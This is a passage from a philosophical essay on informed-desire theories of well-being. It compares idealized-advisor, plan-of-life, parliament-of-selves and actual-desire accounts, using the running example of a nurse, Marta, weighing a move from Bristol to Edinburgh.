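Sidgwick and Harsanyi defined a person's good by what an improved version of him would want for himself. This causes trouble whenever the improved version and the actual person have different needs. crazy88 and a co-author give the example of a man who wants to see a film and would benefit from looking up when it starts. A fully informed version of him already knows the time, so he has no desire to look it up. If only the informed version's wishes count, looking up the time does the actual man no good, even though he'll miss the film if he doesn't. The same would be true of asking for directions or taking a medical test, since a person who knew everything would want to do neither.

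Taste causes a similar problem. Heathwood quotes James Griffin, who granted that he might want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but pointed out that he would first need to train his palate. Until he does, giving him caviar would not benefit him.

Railton's solution was to make the informed version of a person an advisor, who considers the actual person's situation and forms a wish about what that person should want or pursue. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) sets out the conditions. The advisor is fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances, makes no cognitive errors, and never fails in instrumental rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends). The actual person keeps all his ignorance and his untrained palate. The advisor knows the film times, but he wants the actual man to look them up because he knows the man doesn't know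 them. He can love caviar without wanting the actual man to eat any.

The theory's weak point is the advisor's motive. Heathwood imagines an advisor who finds his ignorant counterpart pathetic and wishes him ill. Even an advisor without contempt may have his own purposes. In Shemmer's comparison, John wants his neighbor to clean their shared path more often, but this is evidence only of John's goals, not of what is good for the neighbor. Stipulating that the advisor is benevolent would make the theory circular, because a benevolent person is one who wants what is good for someone else, and the theory was supposed to define what is good for someone.

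Shemmer tries two requirements that don't mention the person's good. The advice has to be reasonable, and the advisor has to be able, in principle, to justify it to the actual person or to somebody that person has reason to trust. Suppose the advisor has had a religious conversion that his information permitted but didn't require. He may want the actual person to convert too, but he can't justify that advice to him, so it doesn't count. Shemmer thinks this is the only coherent reading of Railton, but argues that it conflicts with ordinary intuitions about well-being, so a theorist has to give up one or the other.

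### What the designer has to settle

A designer who accepts the general approach still needs to decide which facts the improved person learns. The least demanding choice is full information about an option and its consequences. This changes the person very little, but she may then want a job only because she has never heard of a better one. Shemmer describes a more demanding version, in which she knows about every life available to her, can understand what she knows, and has experienced each of those lives. That removes more mistakes, though philosophers dispute whether one mind could hold so much. Brandt's version, which limits her to the available evidence, lies between the two. It suits a designer who has to carry out the procedure and can't give anyone facts that nobody has.

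The next condition is how vividly the person imagines the outcomes. *The Problem of Defective Desires* (Heathwood, 2005) describes a man who needs his tooth drilled and knows that going to the dentist is in his long-term interest, but still doesn't want to go. More facts won't help him, but vividly imagining a month of toothache might. A vivid picture can also mislead. A film of a surgeon at work could put a patient off an operation she badly needs. A fair procedure would have her imagine her recovery, and her life without the operation, in as much detail as the incision.

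A person's preferences must be somewhat coherent, because circular preferences, like those about the desserts, don't produce a ranking. A designer could also have the person resolve every conflict among her wants, which would make optimization much easier. But she may value both adventure and security without having settled how much of one she would give up for the other. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, note that people often resolve such conflicts according to their circumstances and how someone presents the issue. If the designer demands complete coherence, the order in which he raises the conflicts could therefore affect the answer.

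The designer has to decide how long the procedure should last. A weekend is short enough to test on a real person. Ten years would expose more errors, but the woman at the end might have little in common with the one at the start. crazy88 and a co-author distinguish an idealized agent, which has specified traits such as perfect logic, from an extrapolated agent, which is whatever the person would become through a specified series of changes. A designer who chooses extrapolation has to say when the changes stop, and the result need not be ideal in any respect.

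The designer must also decide what to do with desires that a person disowns. Derek Parfit imagined injecting someone with a drug that would make her wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which he would always supply. If welfare is the sum of fulfilled desires, she gains from this every day, yet few people would agree to it. One response is to count only desires that a person wants to have. This would exclude, for example, the racist instincts that some people wish they didn't have, a case Franklin and colleagues mention. But as Heathwood points out, some people never examine their desires and animals can't, yet we don't think that all their lives are worthless.

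A more modest rule would discard only the desires that a person actively rejects. It would still count the desires of animals and unreflective people, but it may give too much weight to a person's rejection of a desire. A young man brought up to be ashamed of his attraction to other men may sincerely wish he didn't feel it, and it would be terrible to conclude that love is no good for him. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood, 2019) counts only desires that involve genuine attraction, like Jill's toward the wine, whatever the person thinks of them on reflection. This test would exclude the desire of Parfit's addict if he reaches for the syringe every morning without finding it appealing, but it would count the young man's attraction despite his shame.

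### Malice, sacrifice and other people's lives

Fred Feldman described a terrorist who hates children and wants nothing more than to see them suffer. Learning all the facts would not obviously make him stop wanting this. Heathwood (2005) accepts that the terrorist is well off if he gets what he wants, and thinks this partly explains why the case is so maddening. A theory of welfare doesn't imply that his success is good, or that anyone should help him.

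Harsanyi agreed that such desires should not guide policy, and he excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice when adding up people's preferences to decide what is best for society. Excluding them does not deny that a sadist benefits from what he enjoys. A designer can therefore include malicious desires when describing one person's good and remove them when combining it with other people's. This keeps the description of the sadist accurate, but somebody has to decide what counts as malice. Resentment of a rich neighbor, for example, may be envy or a justified complaint about how he got rich.

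Generous desires create a different problem, close to the one Fanciullo raised about choices. If a woman's good is whatever she most wants when fully informed, and she knowingly chooses to give a kidney to a stranger, the donation can't be a sacrifice. Mark Overvold, who raised this difficulty, proposed counting only desires for things that can't happen unless the person exists. The stranger could recover even if the donor had died, so the recovery doesn't add to her welfare. But the rule also excludes a fan's desire for her team to win, which may be among her strongest. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* adds that counterexamples similar to those that motivated this kind of restriction arise even among desires about one's own life.

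In *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, Barrett sorts desires by whose sake they are held for. A mother can want her daughter to win a prize for the daughter's sake or for her own. A designer using this approach could count only the desire she has for her own sake toward her welfare. That seems closer to the truth than sorting desires by their content, since parents do benefit when some of their hopes for their children come true. It is also harder to apply, because the mother may not know how much of her hope is for herself.

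### Procedural and substantive conditions

A designer who dislikes an answer can always add a condition that removes it, though Greaves and Lederman refused to add one to rule out counting grass. In *How to be a Subjectivist*, Sobel (2017) explains which conditions a subjectivist can use. Subjectivists think that a person's own attitudes make things good for her, so they can't use a substantive condition, which requires the improved person to want what is worth wanting, whatever her own concerns are. A procedural condition requires only that her preferences be, for example, consistent or based on accurate forecasts, and it doesn't directly rule out wanting any particular thing.

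Requiring accurate information and ruling out circular preferences are procedural conditions. A rule against pointless desires is substantive, and so is a rule against malicious ones if it is part of the definition of a person's good. Discarding desires that the person disowns is closer to procedural, because it depends on the person's own attitudes. A designer may have good reasons for a substantive condition, but must then defend it as an objective-list theorist would.

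Sobel admits that nobody has fully worked out this distinction, and a condition can be procedural and still be absurd. One could define a person's good as whatever she wants on Tuesdays, or while wearing a hat, without favoring any particular object of desire. Sobel therefore adds that the procedure has to reveal what the person genuinely cares about. He thinks learning what an option is really like does this, since a desire based on a false picture of the option isn't a response to the option itself. He allows that the person might disagree, because people can be wrong about what they care about. This requirement has to exclude conditions like Tuesdays and hats, but it is also where a designer's own outlook can most easily enter. For example, Harsanyi's condition that people be in a calm state of mind seems neutral, but it may favor what cautious people want over what passionate people want.

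### One wish under four sets of conditions

Marta, a nurse in Bristol, wants to move to Edinburgh in September to be near her partner, Daniel. She has eighteen months left on a midwifery course and wrongly believes that she can transfer her credits. Because her father worked abroad when she was small, being apart from people she loves frightens her more than it otherwise would. She and Daniel have never lived in the same city.

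| Conditions | What changes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Marta knows and fully imagines the consequences of each option | Move in September |
| Plan of life | She also compares whole plans by how well they serve her fundamental desires | Finish the course, then move |
| Cognitive psychotherapy | She confronts her desires with the facts until some of them fade | Stay in Bristol and visit |
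| Advisor | Marta stays the same, and an informed version of her considers her situation | Spend the summer in Edinburgh before deciding |

With foresight, Marta learns about the credits and imagines starting the course again. She also imagines the coming winter without Daniel. She is as afraid as before and no more patient, so she would go.

Under Rawls's conditions, her relevant fundamental desires are to be a midwife and not to live apart from the man she loves. Moving now would probably mean giving up the career, whereas waiting eighteen months would let her have both. The wait seems unbearable mainly because it comes first, which Rawls doesn't treat as a reason against waiting.

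Cognitive psychotherapy weakens Marta's desire not to live apart from Daniel. Whenever she feels the old dread, she reminds herself that he calls every night and has always arrived when he said he would. After some months the dread fades, and so does much of her wish to live in the same city. She still loves Daniel, but weekends together now seem enough, and she would rather stay near her friends.

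The advisor already knows how Marta and Daniel would get on if they lived near each other, so she doesn't need a trial herself. But she also knows that Marta would keep doubting any decision she made without one. She therefore wants Marta to spend the summer in Edinburgh, for the same reason that the informed filmgoer wants his counterpart to look up the times.

If the credits had transferred and Marta's childhood had been uneventful, moving in September might have been the right choice under all four sets of conditions. A designer can check whether several reasonable sets lead to the same verdict, and if they do, he doesn't need to choose among them. Marta's case is hard because the verdicts differ, depending on whether the choice should be based on her fear, her plans, or what she would feel once the fear had gone.

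### Preferences about the conditions

Marta might say that her fear is part of how she loves people and that she doesn't want anyone to reason it away. Franklin and colleagues argue that the usual requirements for idealized preferences, such as rational reflection, full information and enough time, are themselves meta-preferences, or preferences about what one's preferences should be. Someone else could believe that her own true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of her life. The paper concludes that what it means to act in a person's best interests depends partly on her meta-preferences, and adds that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

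It also describes preferences about how one's preferences form. Marta might be happy to lose her fear through conversations with Daniel, but object if an app removed it with messages too brief for her to notice. She would end up wanting the same things either way, so a designer who looked only at her final preferences would miss her objection.

A defender of Railton can reply that his conditions are a claim about what makes advice worth taking, not anybody's preference, and that this claim could be true even if Marta disliked it. This reply works best for factual accuracy, since hardly anyone wants to choose a city because of a mistake about course credits. It is less convincing for calmness or detachment, which some people reasonably distrust.

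Asking Marta to choose the conditions doesn't settle everything, though. She may believe she decides best when she is upset, and her record may show that she doesn't. If the designer corrects that belief before consulting her, he imposes a condition of his own. He can keep it small by correcting only plain factual errors and then letting her views about the remaining conditions count. But he has to start with some condition unless he is willing to use her preferences as they are.

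### The case for actual desires

Some philosophers think a person's desires should count even when they arose from false beliefs. In *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Murphy (1999) rejected the usual demand for corrected desires, seeing no reason to discount a desire merely because a false belief caused it. A blog post, *desires based on false beliefs* (2010), supports the point with a man who came to hate Joe because he wrongly believed that Joe had injured him. If the man wants only to see Joe punished for the injury, Joe's suffering can't give him what he wants, because there was no injury. The simple theory therefore already implies that he gains nothing. If he has come to want Joe to suffer even if Joe is innocent, the false belief explains how the desire began, but the desire no longer depends on it.

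Heathwood's 2005 paper makes the simple theory precise. Each fulfilled desire for something wanted for its own sake adds to a person's welfare in proportion to its intensity, and each frustrated one subtracts in the same way. Suppose a thirsty man wants to drink from a river, not knowing that it is polluted. His desire to drink has an intensity of 6, his desire not to be ill 9, and his desire to go hiking tomorrow 4. If he drinks, he fulfills the first desire but frustrates the other two, so the total is 6 − 9 − 4 = −7. If he doesn't, the total is −6 + 9 + 4 = 7. As with the cherry pie, the theory implies that he is better off not drinking.

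Heathwood also requires that a desire last until the person gets what he wants and continue while he has it. Someone who buys a gadget after watching late-night advertisements may no longer want it when it arrives, in which case it does him no good. If he is still delighted with it a month later, Heathwood accepts that it benefits him, and thinks it would be paternalistic to deny this because of how the desire began. Similarly, Heathwood holds that the grass counter's life may lack excellence, but that excellence is different from welfare and stopping him would probably harm him.

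This approach avoids the problems with film times and caviar because it uses only the actual person's preferences. It also avoids the problem that *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes, in which each correction to the simple theory looks necessary but the corrected theory loses one of the main reasons for basing welfare on desire. Lin (2021), in *Philosopher Spotlight*, summarizes his earlier paper arguing that subjectivists needn't idealize. His defense is conditional, since he rejects subjectivism himself, partly because of what it implies about newborn infants.

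Idealizers often cite people who have learned to want little because they could never get more. *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences* (2020) argues that it is a mistake to erase or replace such attitudes by appealing to idealized conditions. This is respectful in one way, since a poor woman's contentment with her garden is her own. But if she is content only because her husband has never let her work, it seems wrong to conclude that she has lost nothing. Heathwood's theory can count this as a loss if she would have had more and stronger desires fulfilled in another life, but it can't count her lack of ambition as bad for her in itself.

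Sobel begins his answer to the defenders of actual desires with a case much like the glass of bleach, in which a supposed gin and tonic is really petrol and tonic. He concludes that attitudes have authority when they respond to their object as it really is. He also thinks the two sides are closer than they look, because both want the attitudes that count to be accurately informed about their object. Heathwood's requirement that the desire persist partly ensures this, because by the time a desire counts, the person has the thing and usually knows what it is like.

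The sides still differ over how to compare lives. Traditional idealizers have a well-informed person compare them directly, while on views like Heathwood's each life has its own welfare total, and anyone can compare the totals. A designer who uses actual desires must therefore predict which desires Marta would have in Bristol and in Edinburgh, and how many would go unfulfilled in each city. This is difficult, but the prediction is about a real woman, and events could partly confirm it.

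The totals also depend on how each choice would change Marta. Suppose that after a year in Edinburgh she no longer wanted to be a midwife. Her desire would stop counting as frustrated, and the move would look better. That may be the right result if she had found work she liked more. But if she had simply given up, her case would resemble that of Sidgwick's contented pig, and his reason for consulting her before the move would still apply.

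## Testing whether the idealized standard holds up

Every set of conditions for deciding what is good for Marta, the nurse who wants to move to Edinburgh, assumes that an improved version of her could know what her possible lives would be like, compare them and reach one answer. In the 1990s several philosophers doubted that anyone could do this. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the whole approach was "unworkable", and crazy88 and a co-author discuss four of his objections. These objections are strongest against the demanding theories, in which the advisor knows everything about each life open to the person, including how it would feel to live it.

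### Comparing whole lives

Marta's outlook at 28 will differ from her outlook at 50, and the difference may remain even if she has all the facts at both ages. She therefore has a fully informed self for each moment of her life, and these selves may give conflicting advice. A theorist who listens to only one of them has to explain why. Sidgwick considered using the self at the moment of choice, the obvious candidate, but that would let a 20-year-old who cares nothing about old age settle how much she should save for it. A theorist who combines the selves' advice has to decide how to weigh a strong wish at 28 against a mild one at 50, which is much like comparing the gains of two different people. The theorist could instead claim that all of Marta's informed selves would agree, but that seems unlikely and would need an argument.

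Different choices can also produce different selves. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist imagines someone who knows that if she marries she will prefer to be single, and that if she stays single she will prefer to be married. Waiting to see what she prefers won't help her decide, because she will prefer the other option whichever one she chooses.

Sobel also claimed that a person can't evaluate some lives without living them. But an advisor who lived Marta's possible lives one after another would carry her memories of each life into the next. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) recalls his example of a first kiss, in which someone who has kissed many people can no longer find out what a kiss would be like for a person who has never kissed anyone. The most plausible remedy he could find was amnesia, with the advisor forgetting each life before beginning the next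 and regaining all her memories at the end.

Sobel thought this would go wrong when the memories returned. Suppose the advisor remembers one life as a nun and another spent gambling for forty years. Remembering the nun's prayers may be nothing like praying them, so she may misjudge how good the nun's life was. She might also go mad. A designer could stipulate that she stays sane, but crazy88 and the co-author point out that anyone similar enough to Marta to set the standard for her might be unable to stay sane through the process.

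One reply is that the advisor could assess a life accurately without adopting the point of view of the person living it. Anton Tupa argues this in a dissertation described in Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a web post that surveys the debate. The claim is easy to accept for a life with chronic back pain, which Marta can rank below the same life without it, but harder to accept for a religious vocation, where part of the question is how the life looks to someone who believes in it. Gwern also dismisses the worry about madness, arguing that Sobel pictures a vastly powerful reasoner as if it were human. But giving the advisor a mind that can hold a thousand lives makes her less like Marta, and the theory began from what Marta would want.

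Sobel's last objection is that an advisor who has known far better lives might decide that Marta would be better off dead. Death is sometimes better for a person, so the advice alone doesn't show that the advisor is mistaken. Sobel worried about how the advisor might reach that conclusion. Someone imagining her own life after severe brain damage may find it unbearable because of everything she would have lost, even though that life might still contain a good deal of pleasure and affection. The advisor could judge Marta's ordinary life in the same way, by how far it falls below her own rather than by how good it is.

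The philosopher Connie Rosati (1995) raised a problem that perfect recall might not solve. She acknowledged that ideal advisors seem to provide a standard for comparing even lives that have almost nothing in common, whether or not anybody could use it to choose. Norlin's (1995) review of her article explains why Rosati thought they couldn't provide one. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness also means choosing whether to develop certain feelings or stifle them. Normal people can fully appreciate either life only if they are already a certain sort of person. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to change character so completely that she would have no character of her own left on which to base a preference.

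Norlin thinks Rosati showed only that trying to imagine such an advisor leads to vexing problems, not that one is impossible. Gwern mentions a thesis by Gerald Beaulieu, who replied that a person with enough memory could appreciate differing viewpoints. This reply has some merit. A woman who was painfully shy at 15 and outgoing at 30 can compare those years, and most people would trust her judgment over that of someone who had always been shy. But she compares them as an outgoing person. If she had been outgoing first and shy later, she might remember both just as clearly and rank them the other way around.

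### A parliament of selves

crazy88 and the co-author avoid most of these difficulties by giving up the single advisor. They take their inspiration from a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A computer simulates many versions of Marta, starting from different ages and developing along different paths. Some of them then sit in a parliament, where they vote on her choices and make trades with one another.

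Suppose five versions of Marta have to decide about Edinburgh, and each scores the two options from 0 to 10.

| Delegate | Move to Edinburgh | Stay in Bristol |
|---|---|---|
| Marta at 30 | 6 | 5 |
| Marta at 35 | 6 | 5 |
| Marta at 40 | 6 | 5 |
| Marta at 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Marta at 60 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 18 | 35 |

Edinburgh wins a simple vote by three to two, while Bristol wins easily on points. Adding up the points only makes sense if a point means the same to every delegate. If the two older women just use more of the scale, and their gap of ten reflects no stronger a preference than the others' gap of one, then Edinburgh should win.

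The delegates can get around this by trading votes. The two older women could offer to support the 35-year-old on a question that matters more to her, such as whether to specialize in home births, in return for her vote for Bristol. Three votes are enough to carry both decisions. The strength of each woman's wishes then affects the result without anyone having to measure those wishes on a common scale.

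No delegate has to live more than one life, so nobody needs amnesia. The conflicting selves have a procedure for deciding, and none of them needs Rosati's impartial standpoint, because each can argue for what she cares about. But no delegate can compare her life with all the others. If experience is necessary for judging some lives, the delegates may make mistakes about them and trade away something valuable.

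A designer also has to decide who gets a seat. In Bykvist's case, every married delegate would vote for staying single and every unmarried delegate would vote for marriage, so whoever allocates the seats decides the vote. crazy88 and the co-author imagine a person who would be driven insane by most of her possible lives. Choosing her delegates at random might produce "a vote by the mad". They add that sufficiently accurate simulations might be moral agents, in which case the people who run the parliament would have responsibilities toward its members.

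The parliament doesn't clearly answer the objection that an advisor might think Marta better off dead. If most of the delegates are far wiser and happier than Marta, they may all look down on her life for the same reason, and adding more delegates like them won't correct a bias they share. A designer could reserve seats for versions of Marta who have changed very little. They would probably value her life more fairly, but they would also keep more of the ignorance that idealizing her was meant to remove.

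### Why a person might ignore her advisor

Even an advisor who could compare every life might leave Marta unmoved. Rosati held that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. In one version of this requirement, which Shemmer quotes, learning that she would want something for herself under ideal conditions should move her somewhat, even if the thing still doesn't appeal to her.

Norlin illustrates the problem with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how uncomfortable this makes them, her advisor must be able to empathize with them, and may come to care about sparing their feelings. But if the woman lacks empathy, she may see no reason to want what the advisor wants for her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate, who doesn't have to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her that loves chocolate would.

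Sobel thinks this kind of alienation is rarer than the critics suggest. Visitors to a town ask people with similar tastes where to eat, and it would be odd for them to refuse the advice because they don't yet want the food. A person who would love butter pecan ice cream if she tried it already has the palate that makes it suit her, so tasting it reveals something about her as she is. In the chocolate case, by contrast, the tactless woman's advisor has acquired a capacity that the woman lacks.

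Rosati was less certain than her critics sometimes imply. She allowed that Marta could grant authority to an advisor who isn't the same person as her in the ordinary sense, if the advisor's informed standpoint addresses the concerns that made Marta look for a better view. But Rosati also worried that informing someone changes her personality so much that it might introduce traits she would find repugnant. In a related argument, she claimed that these theories identify people with their current motivations and so can't handle questions about what kind of person to become. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's motivations can include her ideals. If the tactless woman already wishes she were kinder, an empathetic advisor isn't a stranger to her.

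Norlin suggests limiting "full information" to everything the person is capable of knowing. Rosati might accept the theory with that limit. She already uses a similar standard, which she calls ordinary optimal conditions, in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Marta could come close to meeting these conditions in an ordinary week, and she would recognize the version of herself who met them.

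If we use this limit to define welfare, however, harmful choices can count as good for the person who makes them. Suppose someone took up smoking before anybody knew that it caused cancer. With all the information then available, he might still have wanted to smoke, and the theory would imply that smoking was good for him. Loeb (1995) thinks theorists are trying to satisfy two intuitions, one about what can move a person and the other about what she would know from a better position, and that no single theory can accommodate both. The examples of the smoker and the tactless woman support his view. An advisor who knew about cancer would serve the smoker better, but the further an advisor is from what a person can know and feel, the more easily she can ask why she should listen.

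### The watch argument

In his 2005 article "Why Idealize?", David Enoch asked why a subjectivist should improve a person's desires at all. Someone who wants to know the time has reason to put a new battery in his watch, because the time doesn't depend on the watch and a working watch tracks it better. But if his watch determined the time, he would have no such reason to replace the battery, because a slow watch would be just as right as a good one.

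A subjectivist who idealizes seems to be in the second position. He says that informed desires ground welfare, so there is no independent fact about welfare for those desires to get right. Enoch concluded that the subjectivist can't appeal to the usual reason for seeking better conditions. The subjectivist can say that idealizing gives more plausible answers about bleach or bad marriages, but Enoch thought a theory needs some rationale besides matching the answers people already accept. Otherwise the theorist is only adjusting the conditions until they give the answers he wanted.

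Sobel replied that the procedure does track something independent: what the options are like. When researchers want to know which flavor of ice cream a person likes best, they might have her rinse her mouth between samples, vary the order, and make sure she is equally hungry each time. They can choose these precautions without any idea which flavor she should prefer. In the same way, a designer can show Marta what life in Edinburgh would be like without assuming that she ought to live there. Sobel also doubted that idealizers were trying to rig the result. Critics often complain that nobody can tell what a fully informed person would want, which would make full information a strange choice for someone who already had an answer in mind.

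He had a further reason, which the petrol and tonic case illustrates. A desire based on a false picture of an option isn't a desire for the option as it really is. So a subjectivist who thinks that wanting something makes it good for a person has good reason to check that the person wants the option itself.

This rationale supports accurate information and vivid imagination better than it supports calmness or coherence. Sobel accepts that a procedure loses the rationale to the extent that it can't accurately forecast what a person's options would be like, and his own first-kiss objection was that no procedure could do this for every life. He still wrote in 2009 that informed-desire theories remained the most plausible account of well-being available.

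Enoch answered Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, which begins by observing that philosophers who reduce value to our responses rarely count all of our actual responses. In his 2005 article, Enoch had already demanded a rationale for any such restriction, even from philosophers who rely only on actual desires but ignore some of them. Someone who shares Enoch's view could grant Sobel that an informed desire is more truly a desire for its object, and still ask why that should give it authority over a person's welfare. Sobel can reply that giving informed desires this authority is the most natural way to develop the thought that a person's desires determine her good. This will probably satisfy someone who already finds that thought attractive, but it won't persuade anyone else.

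Enoch exempted one kind of theory from his original challenge. He believes that people trust a well-informed judgment more than a hasty one because they ordinarily treat value as independent of what they want. A revisionary subjectivist thinks this picture of value is mistaken but the practice of trusting informed judgments is worth keeping under a new understanding. Enoch conceded that such a theorist can appeal to the practice to justify idealizing. This is a large exemption, because Sobel counts Brandt and Railton among those who offered their theories as revisionary. The drawback is that if Marta asks what is really good for her, meaning something that would be true whatever she wanted, the revisionist has to tell her that her question has no answer and offer her a different question.

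### Three ways to choose a procedure

A subjectivist who has a good reason to idealize still needs to say which procedure determines a person's values. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith explains the difficulty by comparing people with an imaginary robot. Its programmers have written "maximize paperclips" in a separate part of its software, so they can give it more knowledge and intelligence without changing its goal. People have no such component, because their desires, habits and beliefs are mixed together, and the procedure has to turn this mixture into a set of values. The subjectivist can't require the procedure to preserve a person's real values, since on the subjectivist's view those values are whatever the procedure produces.

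An idealized standard has to exclude changes caused by brainwashing or blows to the head, and the line is hard to draw. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or logical errors, would turn him into an egoist. After reading it, he would think he had discovered a better way to live, but now he regards it as brainwashing. One test is whether the method would have worked with any content. If an orator could have persuaded him of anything, that seems to count against the orator. But people become attached to whatever town they grow up in, and few would call that brainwashing. The novel, meanwhile, may work only because of what it says, in which case it would pass the test despite the altruist's objection.

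Carlsmith considers three ways for the theorist to decide such cases. One is to look for a procedure that is right for everyone, whatever their attitudes. Full information is the best candidate, since a person who has it has learned everything the world can teach her. But it would require an enormous mind, so Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light instead of happy puppies. The patterns are probably not conscious, and the being can't explain their appeal to the present Carlsmith. Carlsmith can't tell whether it has seen something precious or has become an alien whose wishes he has no reason to follow. He adds that few people would decide whether to put down a dog by asking what the dog would want if it had a godlike mind.

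Full information may not produce a single answer either. A man might fall in love with a trainee doctor who admires the Stoics, move to another state with her, read Seneca and adopt her friends' politics. If he had met somebody else first, he might have read the same books years later and thought little of them. An idealized version of him would eventually read every book and have every experience, but the order might still affect what he ended up valuing, which philosophers call path dependence. He also can't learn from facts alone how to balance a simple moral principle against a strong intuition that conflicts with it, or whether to trust his calm judgments over his passionate ones. The philosopher Nick Beckstead suggested borrowing the standards of reasoning that work in science and mathematics. Carlsmith asks why those standards should apply to values if, as subjectivists believe, there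 is no independent truth about values to find.

The theorist could instead use each person's actual attitudes to choose the procedure. This fits the spirit of subjectivism, and it would respect Marta's wish that nobody reason away her fear of separation. But Marta may be as undecided about procedures as she is about Edinburgh. If her choice of procedure depends on the weather or what she had for breakfast, asking her which mood best represents her will only raise the same problem. It is also unclear why her views about procedures should take priority over her other desires, since both are her attitudes. And if her present views determine which procedure is right, she can't be mistaken about it, yet people do seem to make such mistakes. Someone might endorse a method of reflection, discover that it would have her give up her closest friendships, and reasonably decide that the method was wrong.

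To allow for these mistakes, the theorist might use the procedure that Marta would choose after idealization. But he then has to say which idealization he means, and giving the same answer again would be circular. He could avoid the circle by accepting any procedure that a person would endorse after going through it. Carlsmith objects that this "self-ratification" is too easy to achieve, and far too many procedures would pass. If someone brainwashed Marta into caring only about paperclips, she would probably endorse the brainwashing afterward because it had led her to care about paperclips.

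A standard that mixes actual and idealized attitudes also needs a point where the idealizing stops. Carlsmith imagines defining his good as whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies spending a thousand years checking each step. He can't see why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another layer of checking. The procedure is supposed to determine what is good for him, so each arbitrary limit becomes part of the definition. If it were only a way of getting better advice, he could stop when the extra benefit became too small to matter.

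### Convergence and vagueness

None of this would matter much if every reasonable procedure led to the same conclusions. Carlsmith accepts that this could happen, and calls it convenient. A designer can get some evidence of whether it does by varying the order in which people learn things and checking whether their conclusions change. But agreement among a few people over a weekend is weak evidence about what vastly more informed versions of them would want.

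Idealized versions of a person can also agree for a bad reason. Carlsmith imagines an idea so infectious that every version of him adopts it while becoming fully informed, however careful they are. He would still want to say that they had gone wrong, even though they all agreed. An objective-list theorist can say this, because on that view there is a truth they could have missed. A subjectivist can say it only if some attitude of Carlsmith's counts against the result, and there may be no such attitude left after idealization.

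If the procedures don't converge, a theorist can accept that the standard is vague in some cases but clear in others. In the same way, some people are certainly bald, even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs it takes not to be. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his idealized selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him even if those selves disagreed about much else. A commenter on Gwern's post similarly argues that if equally qualified advisors disagree about which of two lives to recommend, the lives may be incomparable, and ranking them would be an overclaim.

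This answer works well for lives at the extremes. It helps less in Marta's case, because the procedures disagree over the decision she has to make. The comparison with baldness is also imperfect, because it doesn't matter if a few borderline cases go unclassified, but two paths of reflection could lead Marta to firm and opposite convictions about whether to be a midwife. A designer could accept that both lives are good for her and leave the choice to her, but not if he were building a system to choose for her.

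Carlsmith draws the more radical conclusion that he would treat his hypothetical selves as possible advisors and decide how far to trust each of them. When a friend was distressed by the thought that his idealized self might turn out to be a villain, Carlsmith replied that the friend was free to reject that self. Carlsmith most trusts a ghost of himself who can go anywhere and has unlimited patience but is not much cleverer than he is. He admits that he hasn't worked out how choosing among these selves could avoid being arbitrary. His view explains why knowing what one would want under ideal conditions can leave a decision open, but it also means that Marta can no longer determine what is good for her by finding the right procedure.

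### Definitions and estimates

Gwern thinks Sobel's arguments depend on the assumption that the advisor must never be wrong. It is fair to demand that of a definition of welfare, but an estimate only has to be accurate enough for its purpose. A designer estimating what is good for Marta can tolerate an advisor who has never experienced a true first kiss, or a delegate who slightly undervalues life in a convent.

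Gwern adds that no moral system could meet a demand for perfection. Computer scientists have proved that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If bombs were set to explode when certain programs stopped, no moral system could always determine whether defusing them was urgent. A commenter gives an easier case, in which Alice spends a day reading a good book and Bob spends it being attacked by angry baboons. Nobody needs a perfect advisor to see which day was better. Another commenter replies that solving an easy case doesn't solve the general problem. He's right that it doesn't provide a general definition of welfare, but a health agency can do a lot of good with the cases people can judge.

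Enoch's watch argument doesn't threaten estimation, because a hedonist already treats Marta's considered judgments as evidence of what she enjoys, and so has the usual reason to improve evidence. The problems Carlsmith raises are harder to escape. An estimate can be wrong only if there is a fact for it to get wrong. If informed preferences ground Marta's welfare, and equally good procedures give her opposite preferences about midwifery, then further measurement can't show which preference is closer to the truth. crazy88 and the co-author offer their parliament as a way of learning what a person values, but that description is accurate only when the person's values are definite enough to learn.

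Errors in the same direction also damage an estimate. If every advisor undervalues ordinary lives, consulting more advisors will only make the designer more confident in a false conclusion. The same is true if the process of informing people exposes them all to the same manipulation. A designer can tolerate the occasional misjudged life but needs a separate check for shared biases, such as asking people who live ordinary lives how they value their own lives.

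In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agrees that idealization fails as a definition but defends it as a useful heuristic. People who are competing with one another or trying to avert a disaster are in a poor position to work out what is good. They may be able to describe a version of themselves who is free of those pressures, and trust that version to choose the next improvement better than they could. The version at each small step would have to approve the next one. This is a stricter test than asking the person at the end whether she is glad of how she got there, because someone who opposes brainwashing can refuse the first step toward it.

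Christiano doesn't claim that small steps are neutral. A person has conflicting desires, and an early change may strengthen some at the expense of others, just as an early reform can change who holds power in a group. He also expects the method to lose its value quickly once it has fixed the most obvious problems. Marta would almost certainly approve of correcting the mistake about her course credits as a first step. Removing her fear of separation would change which of her desires prevailed, and she might approve of it on a day when Daniel had called but refuse on a day when he hadn't.

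## Inferring considered preferences from inconsistent choices

Anyone talking to Marta could notice that her answer about her fear changed from day to day and ask her why. Economists usually can't question the people they study, so they work from records of what those people bought, saved or took from a shelf. From these records, they try to work out what the same people would have chosen without errors.

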